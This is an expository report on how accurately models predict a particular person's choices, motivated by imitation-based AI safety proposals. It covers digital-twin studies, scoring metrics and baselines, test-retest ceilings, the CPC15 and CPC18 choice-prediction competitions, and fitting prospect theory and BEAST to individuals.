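# How accurately models predict what a specific person would do

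## What it means to predict one person, and how accuracy is measured

Psychologists, economists and marketers have long tried to predict human behaviour, but mostly that of groups, such as how many shoppers will buy a product or which way a district will vote. Some proposals for making artificial intelligence (AI) safe depend on a harder task, in which an AI predicts what one particular trusted person would do in its place and then does that. Such a system can behave only as well as it predicts, so we need to know how accurately a model can predict a specific person's actions before we turn to the philosophical questions.

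*Imitation-based safety* is the idea that an AI is safe if it does only what a trusted human would have done. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda that mostly favours a different approach, gives the rationale that an agent that imitates aligned human behaviour well enough should also be aligned. Cohen and Hutter (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, call the source of the behaviour the demonstrator and the system that copies it the imitator. They write that, with an imitator, we probably want events to unfold much as they would have if the demonstrator had been acting the whole time. In a closely related approach, the AI estimates how highly a person would rate each available action and takes the one with the highest expected rating. This also requires a prediction, but of the person's judgement rather than their action.

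Developers of language models already use a weak form of imitation. They train models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, so a slightly wrong score can lead to very bad behaviour. The common countermeasure is to penalise a model for departing from a trusted policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) reports that all the leading language models of the time were trained with such a penalty, and that the trusted policy was purely predictive.

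How much the predictor must know about the individual depends on which danger the imitation is supposed to rule out. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator would very likely not cause human extinction, because no human has ever gained total control over humanity and an imitator that did so would be an extremely poor imitation. A good model of people in general might be enough for that argument. But somebody who picks a demonstrator for her caution or honesty picks her for how she differs from most people, and an imitator that acts like the average person would lose those differences.

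A model of a specific person must also predict what she would do in situations that nobody has recorded. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* lists as a caveat that a useful imitator has to maintain high-quality behaviour in novel situations. Here, a *novel task* means one whose structure was absent from the predictor's training data. Predicting behaviour in novel tasks and predicting a particular individual are separate difficulties, and researchers usually study them one at a time. In *2018 Choice Prediction Competition (CPC18)*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues invited entrants to predict choices between gambles. One track covered the behaviour of a whole population in unfamiliar problems, and the other covered the behaviour of individuals in familiar problems. They described these as very different tasks. Neither track required entrants to predict an individual's behaviour in an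 unfamiliar problem, as an imitator would have to do.

### Averages, spreads and individuals

Much of the recent evidence comes from *digital twins*, which are language models given detailed information about a real person and asked to answer as that person would. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, grade these predictions at three levels. Item-mean fidelity means that the average prediction for each question matches the average human answer. Distributional fidelity means that the predictions vary around that average as much as the human answers do, with a distribution of the same shape. Individual fidelity means that each person's prediction differs from the average in the same direction and by the same amount as their actual answer.

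Predictions can match a group's average and spread without being accurate for the individuals in it. Randomly reassigning a perfect set of predictions for one question among the people leaves the average and spread correct, but each prediction now belongs to somebody else. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement*, add that shuffled predictions could even reproduce the measured effect of an experimental treatment while carrying no information about any participant. They also describe the opposite failure, in which the predictions rank people correctly but every prediction is too high or too low.

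Researchers have mostly tested the easier levels. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on language models as stand-ins for people. Of the 52 empirical papers that supported the practice, 35 tested only averages, 11 tested distributions, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's own answers over several questions. The criterion for that last group was narrow, so a few of the other papers do evaluate personalisation in some form. None of the six reported how well a predictor would have scored by giving everyone the average answer.

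### The four parts of an answer

An answer mixes facts about the question with facts about the person, and a score for individual prediction has to pull them apart. The average answer that people give to a question is its *item mean*, and the gap between one person's answer and the item mean is that person's *deviation*. Ahn and colleagues split the deviation further. In slightly simplified form, their model of person *p* answering question *i* on occasion *t* is

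$$z_{pit} = m_i + \theta_p + \gamma_{pi} + \varepsilon_{pit}$$

Here $m_i$ is the item mean. The *person signal*, $\theta_p$, is the stable part of someone's average deviation over many questions: some people simply answer higher than others on nearly everything. The *person-by-item signal*, $\gamma_{pi}$, is the stable part that is peculiar to this person and this question. The *noise*, $\varepsilon_{pit}$, is whatever changes when the same person meets the same question again. (The full model also lets a question's average drift between occasions, and it separates noise that moves all of a person's answers on one day from noise in a single answer.)

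Suppose a question has an item mean of 75 on a 0–100 scale and a woman answers 90, a deviation of 15 points. If she tends to answer 4 points above other people whatever the question, 4 of the 15 points are person signal. If she reliably answers another 8 points higher on this question, those 8 are person-by-item signal. The remaining 3 points are noise, which might be −5 if she answered again next month.

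Predicting the two stable parts requires different knowledge. From a general description of a person's age, personality scores and politics, a model can infer that she is more cautious than most. It can't infer that she is bold with money and timid about medicines unless something in the description bears on money or medicines. Ahn and colleagues found that the person-by-item signal was much the larger of the two in the one dataset where they could measure both, so a general description can leave a substantial gap.

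### What each score rewards

The commonest score for answers on a numerical scale is *distance-based accuracy*, which is one minus the average gap between prediction and answer, as a share of the scale:

$$A = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum \frac{|\hat{z} - z|}{z_{\max} - z_{\min}}$$

where $\hat{z}$ is the prediction, $z$ the real answer and $N$ the number of answers. It rewards closeness, wherever the closeness comes from. Answers on most scales cluster, so a predictor can come close without knowing anything about anyone. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, ran 19 studies on real people and their digital twins and found that answers drawn at random from the scale already scored 0.629.

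*Across-person correlation* measures how well predictions for a single question track the real differences between people. A correlation of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the answers, 0 means no linear relation, and a negative value means that the predictions tend to be higher for people whose answers are lower. It does not measure whether the predictions are too high overall or too close together.

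The difference is clear in an example where four people answer 60, 70, 80 and 90 on a 0–100 scale. The table shows scores for four sets of predictions, each listed in the same order as those answers.

| Predictions | Average (people: 75) | Spread, against the people's | Distance-based accuracy | Across-person correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75, 75, 75, 75 | 75 | none | 90% | undefined |
| 90, 60, 70, 80 | 75 | equal | 85% | −0.2 |
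| 50, 55, 60, 65 | 57.5 | half | 82.5% | 1 |
| 67.5, 72.5, 77.5, 82.5 | 75 | half | 95% | 1 |

Predicting 75 for everybody misses by 15, 5, 5 and 15 points, an average of 10, so it scores 90% without distinguishing between people. The predictions 50, 55, 60 and 65 rank the four people correctly but miss by an average of 17.5 points. They score only 82.5%, which is lower than the score for the right answers assigned to the wrong people. Adding 17.5 to each prediction gives the last row, which has the highest accuracy. Wang and colleagues observe that a common shift like this is easy to correct once a few real answers are available. Correcting the average does not, however, add differences between people that the predictions lack.

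The pattern also appears in real data. Peng and colleagues compared two sets of predictions of how much people felt they lacked control, one based on demographic facts alone and the other on a full record of about 500 earlier answers. The correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555 with the full record, while distance-based accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. They chose this outcome from their studies because the contrast was unusually sharp, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

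An imitator needs to predict a person's score accurately as well as her rank, because it acts on the score and not the rank. If a system correctly places the person it imitates among the most cautious in the sample but underestimates everyone's caution by 20 points, it will still take risks she would refuse.

The constant guess in the table's top row is an *average-person baseline*, which predicts the item mean for everyone and uses nothing about the individual. Without this baseline, an accuracy figure is nearly impossible to interpret. The average used to predict a person's answer must exclude that answer, so Ahn and colleagues divided their participants into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. The median would be a better constant guess than the mean, because it minimises the average distance from people's answers.

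A fair objection to this baseline is that it uses other people's answers to the same question, which a language model facing a new question doesn't have. A model can therefore lose to the baseline because its estimate of the average is wrong, even if its predictions reflect something real about the individual. That is a good reason to report a correlation alongside the comparison. But the objection doesn't make a high accuracy figure evidence of individual prediction, because the baseline shows how much of that accuracy is possible without any information about the individual.

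When correlation is computed across questions for each person, it too can reward a predictor that knows only the average answer to each question. If someone answers 20, 50 and 80 to three questions whose average answers are 25, 50 and 75, the averages correlate perfectly with her answers. Ahn and colleagues avoid this by subtracting each question's average human answer from both the answers and the predictions, pooling all pairs of person and question, and squaring the correlation between what remains. The result, which they call de-meaned R², runs from 0 to 1 and gives no credit to a predictor that knows only the averages.

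For choices among a few options, many researchers prefer a model that gives a probability for each option, and they score it by *negative log-likelihood*. This is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the person actually did, averaged over choices. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, a model that gives each option 50% on every two-way choice scores 0.69. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.44 for Centaur, a language model further trained on choices from psychology experiments, and 0.58 for the original model without that training. These scores mean that Centaur gave the option people chose a probability of about 64% on a geometric average, and the original model about 56%. Scores from different tasks are not directly comparable, because a choice among five options is harder to predict than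 a choice between two.

Negative log-likelihood gives better scores to models whose probabilities reflect their real uncertainty, and it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A model can improve its score just by learning how often people in general pick each option, so a good score alone doesn't show that it can predict a specific person. The metric also barely registers one kind of error that matters for safety. If an otherwise perfect predictor gives a 1% probability to something the person would never do, its score worsens by only about 0.01 per choice. But an imitator that samples its actions from those probabilities would do that thing about once in a hundred decisions.

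### "Normalized accuracy" means two things

People sometimes give different answers when asked the same question twice, and some researchers adjust accuracy scores for this. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, built a digital twin of each one, and had the people take the same surveys twice, two weeks apart. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, the twins picked the same option as their person 68.85% of the time, while the people matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.85, which the paper calls "normalized accuracy". This report uses the term *retest-relative accuracy* for a model's accuracy divided by the rate at which people reproduce their own earlier answers.

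Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, also report a normalized accuracy. Theirs is based on distance and divides only the gap between the predicted and actual answers by the width of the scale. Ahn and colleagues also use "normalized accuracy" in this sense. The two measures are easy to confuse because Joon Sung Park and Michael Bernstein co-wrote both the Park and the Kolluri papers. On Kolluri's measure, 85% means that predictions missed by 15% of the scale on average. Park's measure does not capture distance, and a twin that scored 85% on it here picked a different option from its person nearly a third of the time.

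A predictor can still score well by guessing the average, even after its accuracy is divided by people's self-consistency. Suppose the four people in the table answer again a month later and their answers change by 8 points on average. Their retest accuracy is 92%, so the predictor that guesses 75 for everyone has a retest-relative accuracy of 90/92, or 98%. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) raises a similar concern about the 85% figure. It argues that random guessing is too low a baseline, because knowing the most common answers to typical survey questions can beat chance by a wide margin, but it leaves open what the right baseline would be.

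### Why one answer per question is not enough

Suppose a model predicts that a woman will answer 78 to a question, and she answers 90. The model may have missed something lasting about her, or it may have predicted her usual answer correctly and she happened to answer differently that day. Her single answer is equally consistent with both explanations. If she answers 90 again next month and 91 the month after, the error is the model's. If she answers 77 next month instead, the prediction may have been closer to her usual answer than her first answer was.

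*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) divides prediction error into the part a better model could remove and the noise intrinsic to the problem, and therefore does not judge a theory by its raw accuracy. This noise is relative to the facts the theory uses, so anything those facts leave out counts as unpredictable, including lasting traits that nobody measured. Asking the same person the same question again gives a different limit, because it shows how much of a deviation is stable and could therefore, in principle, be predicted with better information about the person.

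That limit is the *test-retest ceiling*, the best score that any predictor can reach, estimated from how consistently people repeat their own answers. Call the variance of the stable part of people's deviations $S$ and the variance of the noise $N$. If the noise on one occasion has nothing to do with the noise on another, the correlation between deviations on the two occasions is

$$r = \frac{S}{S+N}$$

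A predictor given the exact value of every stable signal and nothing else would reach a de-meaned R² of $r$, the share of the variance that is stable. If that share is 60%, close to what Ahn and colleagues estimated for one large survey, the maximum R² is 60%, and a model that scores 6% has achieved a tenth of that maximum.

By the same algebra, a person's own earlier answer falls short of the ceiling. It contains noise too, so it predicts the later answer with an R² of only $r^2$, which is 36% in this example. A retest-relative accuracy of 1 therefore means only that the model predicts a person as well as one earlier answer would. A model that averaged away the noise could in principle score above 1.

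A model can also be too consistent. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026), written largely at a company of that name that works on synthetic surveys, puts the same question to a model repeatedly and compares its agreement with itself to the agreement that people show. Agreement above the human level counts as an error, just like agreement below it. Whether an imitator should be judged this way depends on its purpose. Cohen and Hutter's 2021 framework allows for a demonstrator who acts partly at random, and a faithful copy of her would vary as often as she does. Someone who wants her settled judgement would prefer a copy without the random variation.

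Retests are imperfect. After two weeks, some people will remember their earlier answers, which makes them look more consistent than they are. After a longer gap, some will have changed their minds for good reasons, but the calculation counts those changes as noise. Often there is no retest at all. The participants in Peng and colleagues' 19 studies answered each question once, so when Ahn and colleagues reanalysed the data, they had to take the stable share from another survey of people in the same pool and assume that it applied. Decisions that a person makes only once, such as a ruling in a particular case or the choice of an operation, can't be retested, so the ceiling on accuracy has to be estimated from similar decisions or guessed.

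## Open competitions to predict choices between gambles

Choices between gambles are much easier to study than one-off decisions. Experimenters can invent as many gambles as they like, pay real money for the outcomes, and give the same person the same gamble repeatedly. Researchers have also run open competitions to predict these choices. The organisers publish the results of a large experiment, which anyone may use to build a model. The winner is the model that best predicts the results of a second experiment on new gambles. Entrants submit their models before the organisers release those results, so nobody can adjust a model to fit them.

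Ido Erev, Eyal Ert and Alvin Roth ran three early contests at the same time, and fourteen teams responded. In one, people read the odds and chose once. In the other two, people learned the odds from experience, choosing once in one contest and repeatedly in the other. The Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *1st Choice Prediction Competition* lists different winners for different tasks. A version of prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of risky choice, best predicted choices from stated odds. Models in which people rely on a few remembered outcomes best predicted choices from experience. The results didn't settle which kind of model to use for somebody who has read the odds and also has some experience.

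The 2015 competition, CPC15, put both situations into one experiment. Erev, Ert and colleagues, in *From Anomalies to Forecasts*, first used 30 gambles to reproduce 14 known departures from the rule of maximising average winnings, then added 60 randomly generated gambles. They published the results for all 90 along with their own model, BEAST, and challenged other researchers to do better on 60 more. Twenty-five teams submitted models, and the top 12 were all variants of BEAST. Seven entries relied mainly on statistical methods such as machine learning, and four of those finished in the bottom four places. The organisers later tried a random forest, an algorithm that averages many decision trees. It would have finished last using only the raw description of each gamble, but it matched BEAST when they added 13 features built from the psychology in BEAST.

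### How BEAST arrives at a choice

The name stands for Best Estimate And Sampling Tools. The model describes a person who compares two options in two ways and adds the results. In slightly simplified notation, she picks option A over option B if

$$(EV_A - EV_B) + (M_A - M_B) + e > 0$$

$EV$ is an option's expected value, the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. $M$ is the option's average payoff when someone imagines how it might turn out, which they do one to three times depending on the person. The last term, $e$, is random estimation noise, which is larger for some people than for others. It is zero when one option is plainly at least as good as the other whatever happens.

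She uses one of four "sampling tools" each time she imagines an outcome:

- The *unbiased* tool imagines outcomes with their true odds. Once she has seen real outcomes, it recalls one of those instead.
- The *uniform* tool treats every possible outcome as equally likely, so a one-in-a-hundred jackpot looms large.
- The *sign* tool registers only whether she gains or loses. It replaces every gain with the full range of payoffs in the problem, and every loss with minus that amount.
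- The *contingent pessimism* tool imagines the worst outcome of each option. It does this only if a gain is possible and the two worst outcomes are not too similar, and otherwise it works like the uniform tool.

As she sees more outcomes, she uses the unbiased tool more often, which makes her more likely to choose whichever option pays better most of the time. Real participants' choices shifted in the same direction. Offered 1 shekel for sure or a 5% chance of 20, they took the gamble 39% of the time before seeing any outcomes and 29% by the last five trials. If the experimenter withholds the odds, she starts with a slightly pessimistic guess and corrects it as she sees payoffs.

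Erev and colleagues work through a choice between 30 shekels for sure (option A) and an even chance of winning 50 or losing 1 (option B). The expected value of B is 24.5, so A leads by 5.5. Suppose the person imagines B three times and gets 50, 50 and −1. The average is 33, which puts B ahead by 3 in the mental sample. If the noise is −2, A's overall advantage is 5.5 − 3 − 2 = 0.5, and she takes the sure 30. If the third imagined outcome had also been 50, B would have been ahead by 20 in the sample and she would have gambled.

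The same arithmetic gives the probability that a person chooses B. Take someone who hasn't yet seen any outcomes and who uses the unbiased tool 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time, which is near the middle of the range that Erev and colleagues fitted. Because the odds here are even, the unbiased and uniform tools both produce a win of 50 half the time. If she imagines B only once, she has a 30% chance of seeing the 50 and being swayed by it. The pessimism tool always produces the −1, and the sign tool can at best produce a tie. With a typical amount of noise, she chooses B about 31% of the time. A person who imagines B twice chooses it about 14% of the time, and one who imagines it three times about 9%. The average is 18%. In the experiment, people chose B 23% of the time before feedback.

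In BEAST, even knowing exactly how many outcomes a person imagines would only move the predicted chance that she picks the risky option between 9% and 31%, so the best prediction for everyone would still be the safe option. The remaining uncertainty comes from which outcomes she happens to imagine.

BEAST underestimates how often people repeat their previous choice. Participants did so 87% of the time before feedback and 83% after it, while the model predicts less than 65%. It also underestimates how strongly some of a person's tendencies correlate. Erev and colleagues noted that these errors could come from the timing of the model's random draws, which doesn't affect its predictions for the group, and they left fixing them to later research.

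The model predicts group averages very well. In CPC15, its forecasts correlated at 0.95 with the share of choices for option B in each gamble. *Over precise predictions cannot identify good choice models* (2022) describes this as explaining more than 90% of the variance in human choices, but this is variance between gambles, after averaging over people.

### CPC18: predicting the population

The 2018 competition, CPC18, added more gambles and a second track for predicting individuals' choices. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes data from 926 people, mostly Israeli undergraduates, on 270 gambles. Each person faced 30 of the gambles and chose 25 times in each. They saw no results for the first five choices, but after each later choice they saw what both options had paid. The public dataset, *All raw data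 for CPC18*, contains 694,500 choices. The organisers paid each participant for one choice picked at random. In the newer experiments, the average payment was about 11 dollars and sessions lasted about 45 minutes, or less than four seconds per choice.

In the population track, entrants forecast how often people would choose option B in 60 new gambles, with a separate forecast for each block of five trials, or 300 in all. They had to submit working code before they saw the gambles. Forty-six teams registered and 20 submitted. The score was the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared gaps between forecast and observed choice rates. The winner scored 0.00569, so its forecasts typically missed by about 7.5 percentage points.

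To make such numbers easier to interpret, the organisers convert them to an *equivalent number of observations* (ENO). This is the number of people one would have to watch before their average choice predicted the next person better than the model does. Suppose a forecast misses the true population rate by $d$. As a prediction for one new person, its expected squared error is $S^2 + d^2$, where $S^2$ is the variance between people facing the same gamble. The average of $k$ observed people has an expected squared error of $S^2 + S^2/k$. The two are equal when $k = S^2/d^2$. Nobody can observe $d$ directly, because the experiment measures the population rate from only $n$ people, and that adds about $S^2/n$ to the measured error. Subtracting it gives

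$$\text{ENO} = \frac{S^2}{\text{MSE} - S^2/n}$$

Each test gamble had 120 participants, and the published scores imply that $S^2$ was about 0.1125. For the winner, that gives 0.1125 / (0.00569 − 0.00094), or 23.7. It would therefore take the average of at least 24 people's choices to predict better than the model.

ENO rises with disagreement between people, because the average of a few people's choices is a poor guide when people vary a lot. A model with the same error can therefore have a higher ENO on gambles that divide people more. A high ENO means that the model predicts the average well, but it doesn't show whether the model can tell one participant from another.

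The winning entry combined machine learning with behavioural theory. It built on Psychological Forest, a baseline published by the organisers, which gave a random forest both BEAST's forecasts and the psychological factors behind them. The winners kept those inputs but replaced the random forest with gradient boosting, which adds small decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors that remain. A variant of BEAST with no machine learning came second, with an ENO of 22.7, and the difference between it and the winner was not statistically significant. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th, with an ENO of 15.2, though the four entries below it all used some.

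Machine learning seems to have refined BEAST here more than replaced it. The winner's forecasts had a correlation of 0.963 with BEAST's. When Plonsky and colleagues retrained the model without BEAST's forecasts, or without the psychological ingredients, its predictions got worse.

Later work suggests that theory helped for reasons beyond the entrants' small training set of 210 gambles. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, November 2025) named the winning model BEAST-GB and tested it on two large datasets. It predicted more accurately than dozens of existing behavioural models and than neural networks trained on extensive data. In experimental settings it had not encountered, it also predicted behaviour better than a forecast that directly carried over what people had done in another setting.

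The transfer result matters more for imitation because BEAST-GB, unlike the average-person baseline, can estimate the average before anyone has answered. But the version that won CPC18 uses only information about the gamble, so it gives the same forecast for everyone.

### CPC18: predicting thirty people

The second track was about predicting individuals. The organisers randomly picked 30 of the 240 people in one of the new experiments. Each person had faced 30 gambles and made 25 choices in each. For each of the 30 people, the organisers hid the choices in five gambles and released the rest. The training set, *Calibration Data for Choice Prediction Competition 2018 (CPC18)*, holds 510,750 choices. It leaves out only the later test experiment and the 3,750 hidden choices.

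Entrants therefore had 625 choices by each target and the choices of at least 90 other people in every hidden gamble. They had to predict how often each target chose option B in each block of each hidden gamble, for a total of 750 predictions.

The organisers' simplest predictor was the average-person baseline, with a separate average for each block of each gamble. They expected to beat it comfortably but could not. After trying many statistical methods and ideas from psychology, they chose a factorization machine as a second baseline. Recommendation systems use this technique to predict what one person will like from the tastes of many others.

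Twelve teams submitted predictions, and none of them beat the average-person baseline. The table gives the two baselines and the five best entries.

| Predictor | Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Average-person baseline | Average choice of other people in that gamble and block | 0.09399 |
| Winner | Nearly the same averages, from a selected part of the data | 0.09405 |
| Second | A variant of BEAST for targets who had behaved like it, the baseline for the rest | 0.09415 |
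| Factorization machine | Patterns across people and gambles | 0.09630 |
| Third | Regression on the baseline, the target's own habits and the expected values | 0.09706 |
| Fourth | The baseline mixed with a random forest | 0.09803 |
| Fifth | Decision-tree regression on gamble features, data about the person and features from BEAST | 0.09973 |

Evan Carter and James Cavanagh won the prize for predicting individuals with an entry that used no information about those individuals. They split the training data ten ways, checked which split gave the most accurate averages, and submitted those averages. The second-placed entry used the records of the people being predicted only to decide when to depart from the average, and it did very slightly worse.

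This happened even though the targets behaved differently from one another. An MSE of 0.094 means the baseline typically missed a person's choice rate by about 31 percentage points. Each of its averages came from at least 90 people, so errors in the averages account for only about 1% of that MSE. Nearly all the rest comes from individuals' deviations from the average, and the entrants made no net progress in predicting those.

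### Why nobody beat the average

Perhaps the deviations were mostly noise. *Over precise predictions cannot identify good choice models* gives the example of a choice between 20 tokens for certain and a 20% chance of 100, where the same person may well choose differently on different occasions. In the abstract of a talk on BEAST-GB, Plonsky attributes much of the difficulty to first choices, which are idiosyncratic, while repeated choices with feedback settle into more stable patterns. If that's right, imitating a person is hard in unfamiliar situations, where anybody is making a first choice.

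But the noise can't be independent from one trial to the next. In CPC15, people choosing between 3 shekels for sure and an 80% chance of 4 took the gamble in 42% of their first five choices. If everyone had had the same independent 42% chance of gambling on each trial, the standard deviation of individual gambling rates would have been 22 percentage points. If everyone had chosen once and stuck to it, the standard deviation would have been 49 points. It was actually 42 points, so most people largely stuck to a choice.

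Someone who repeatedly chooses the same option may have a lasting taste for that sort of gamble, or may have picked on a whim and kept pressing the same button. A model could predict the first person's choices from her other choices, but not the second's. Only a retest after a break could tell the two apart, and CPC18's individual track included none, so its test-retest ceiling is unknown. A score no better than the average could therefore mean that the entrants missed many predictable differences between people or that there were almost none to find.

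Data from the first CPC15 experiment could help answer this. Of its 125 participants, 65 made five choices in each of the 30 gambles without feedback, then returned to each gamble with feedback. Their sixth choice in a gamble came long after their fifth, but before they had seen any outcome from it. Comparing those two choices for each person would give a rough retest within one session. Erev and colleagues compared averages instead, and found that participants who had taken the break gave less weight to rare events on the sixth choice than those who had continued without one. This suggests that some people reconsidered once they stopped repeating themselves.

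A second possibility is that the stable differences exist but are too specific to carry over from one gamble to another. Erev and colleagues measured each participant's tendency to show each of the 14 departures and found mostly weak correlations between them. Overweighting rare events had a correlation of 0.0008 with the Allais paradox, a preference for certainty. Disliking losses had a correlation of 0.07 with avoiding risk in a coin-tossing game with a small chance of a large prize. Leaving aside correlations that came from using the same choices twice, the strongest was −0.39, between overweighting rare events and avoiding risk in the coin-tossing game. People who like long shots in one gamble seem to like them in another, but there is little sign of a general willingness to take risks. However, each tendency was scored from only a few gambles, and noise in those scores would push the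 correlations towards zero.

If differences are that specific, 625 choices per person provide less evidence than they seem to. People mostly repeat their choice within a gamble, so the record is closer to 25 observations than to 625. The 25 gambles vary in payoffs, odds, number of outcomes and ambiguity, and only a few will resemble any given hidden gamble.

The methods may also have been poor, although the teams that worked on this track and answered a survey afterwards reported an average of 85 hours of work and 29 different models. None of the five best entries used the obvious method of fitting BEAST's six personal traits to each target while pulling uncertain estimates towards the population average. One of the seven other teams may have tried it. The factorization machine also did not use the fact that a person's behaviour in one block of a gamble predicts her behaviour in the next.

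Scoring by squared error made the baseline even harder to beat, because it heavily penalizes extreme predictions that turn out wrong. An entry may have ranked the targets correctly in most gambles but lost to the baseline because it exaggerated the differences between them, and the published errors don't rule this out.

A small success could easily have gone unnoticed. If an entrant's predicted deviations had correlated at 0.2 with the real ones, that would have reduced the squared error by at most 0.2², or 4%. The track had just 150 pairings of a person with a hidden gamble, and chance alone can produce differences of that size. Plonsky and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the winner from the fifth-placed entry, which was 6% worse. Still, if a correlation of 0.2 had been easy to achieve, one of the 12 teams would probably have beaten the baseline. The result is decent evidence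 against large, easily found individual differences in these gambles, but weak evidence against modest ones.

The result also applies only to predictions made without seeing any of the target's choices in the hidden gamble. People often repeat their choices, so seeing the first one or two would almost certainly have improved predictions of the rest. A model imitating someone has that advantage only if it can observe her starting the task before it has to act in her place. The targets were also a few randomly selected students making quick choices for small sums. Someone selected for unusual caution might differ from the average more consistently than they did.

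Neither track tested predictions of an individual's choices in an unfamiliar gamble, but the population scores allow a rough estimate. Using the winning model's forecast for everybody would give an expected squared error per person of about 0.1125 from variation between people plus 0.0048 from the model's error about the average. So around 96% of the error in predicting a specific person would come from her differences from other people, and only 4% from having no data on anyone's choices in that gamble. This split depends on the test, because the organisers generated the new gambles with the same procedure as many of the training gambles. On a new kind of task, a model would probably misjudge the average by much more.

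## Cognitive models and neural networks tested on laboratory choices

Psychologists and economists routinely fit models to individuals in other data, although CPC18's leading entrants didn't fit BEAST's personal traits to each target. To model one person, researchers start with a *cognitive model*, a formula for how people choose among options, with a few adjustable numbers called parameters. They search for the parameter values that make the person's past choices most probable, then use those values to predict her future choices.

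One such model is *cumulative prospect theory*, the version of prospect theory that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. Its first part is a value function, $v$, which converts money into subjective value. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, give a gain of $x$ dollars the value $v(x) = x^{\alpha}$ and a loss of $x$ dollars the value $v(-x) = -x^{\beta}$. If α is below 1, a second hundred dollars adds less value than the first. Many versions also multiply losses by a number above 1, because most people mind losing a sum more than they enjoy winning it. The second part is a weighting function, which converts the stated probability $p$ into the weight that the person gives it:

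$$w(p) = \frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

If γ is below 1 and δ is 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. Raising δ increases every weight. A gamble that pays $z_1$ with probability $p$ and $z_2$ otherwise has the value $V = w(p)v(z_1) + (1-w(p))v(z_2)$.

People don't always choose the option with the higher value, so the model also needs a choice rule. A common one is

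$$P(\text{gamble}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta (V_{\text{gamble}} - V_{\text{sure}})}}$$

where θ measures how consistently the person follows her own valuations. At θ = 0 she tosses a coin, and at very high θ she always takes the option she values more.

Suppose Ruth and Tom can each choose between 10 dollars for sure and a 10% chance of 100 dollars, which have the same expected value. Their α and γ differ, but both have δ = 1 and θ = 0.3.

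| | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| γ | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Weight given to the 10% chance | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Value of the gamble | 13.3 | 1.9 |
| Value of the sure 10 dollars | 7.9 | 4.0 |
| Probability of gambling | 83% | 35% |

Inferring a person's parameters from their choices is harder than predicting their choices from known parameters, which is easy. Ruth finds the gamble about as attractive as 18 dollars for sure. Someone with α = 1 and γ = 0.7, who values money in proportion to its amount and overweights the 10% chance a little less, would find it equally attractive. The two would differ on an even chance of 100 dollars, which is worth about 46 dollars to Ruth and 50 to the other person. Distinguishing them takes many varied choices, and more if they choose inconsistently.

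### Fifty-eight models, one person at a time

In *The Wisdom of Model Crowds*, He, Analytis and Bhatia (2021) fitted 58 published models to 76,910 choices made by 825 people in 19 datasets. Each person had made between 50 and 150 choices between two gambles with stated odds. They split each person's choices into ten parts, fitted every model to nine parts and predicted the tenth, then repeated this until they had predicted every choice. They were therefore predicting a specific person's choices between gambles much like those the same person had already faced.

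When all the payoffs were gains, a dual-systems model had the lowest error rate, predicting the wrong option 16% of the time on average. When losses were also possible, two variants of prospect theory had the lowest error rates, the best being 29%. *Beyond analytic bounds* (Agassi and Plonsky, 2024) repeated the analysis using squared error, and a variant of prospect theory came first both on gains and on mixed gambles.

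In a study by He and colleagues, many models each gave the best predictions for at least 2% of people. Combining models, with more weight on those that had fitted the person's other choices well, predicted better than any one model. The variation in which model was best suggests that people differ in how they decide as well as in their parameters, though with so few choices per person, chance must also have affected which model predicted each person best.

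It is hard to tell from these error rates how much the models learned about each person. If 84% of people choose the same option in a typical problem, predicting the majority choice for everyone also gives a 16% error rate. The comparison ranks models against one another, so it is compatible with the CPC18 result that no entry beat the average-person baseline.

Agassi and Plonsky also found four of the 19 datasets unusable. In three, the problem labels didn't match the original experiment. In the fourth, participants faced many of the problems twice, so the same problem could appear in both the training and the test data.

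Prospect theory did much worse in the competitions, where variants of BEAST led. Agassi and Plonsky point to several differences between the studies. He and colleagues fitted models to some of each person's choices and predicted that person's other choices, while the main competitions scored forecasts of the average choice in a new sample. The 19 datasets covered only single choices with fully stated odds and no feedback. The competitions also included hidden odds and repeated choices with feedback. Experimenters had constructed most of the problems in the datasets systematically, some to produce a particular effect, whereas the competition organisers drew the test problems at random from a large space. He and colleagues also excluded any model that needs simulation to make a prediction, which ruled out BEAST.

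To see which differences mattered, Agassi and Plonsky added BEAST to the comparison, along with AdaBEAST, a more flexible version that lets the mix of sampling tools vary freely and drops the fixed weight on expected value. The original BEAST predicted people with a record poorly on gains and decently on mixed gambles, while AdaBEAST came tenth on gains and fifth on mixed gambles. But AdaBEAST beat all 58 models on the only two datasets that consisted entirely of randomly selected problems.

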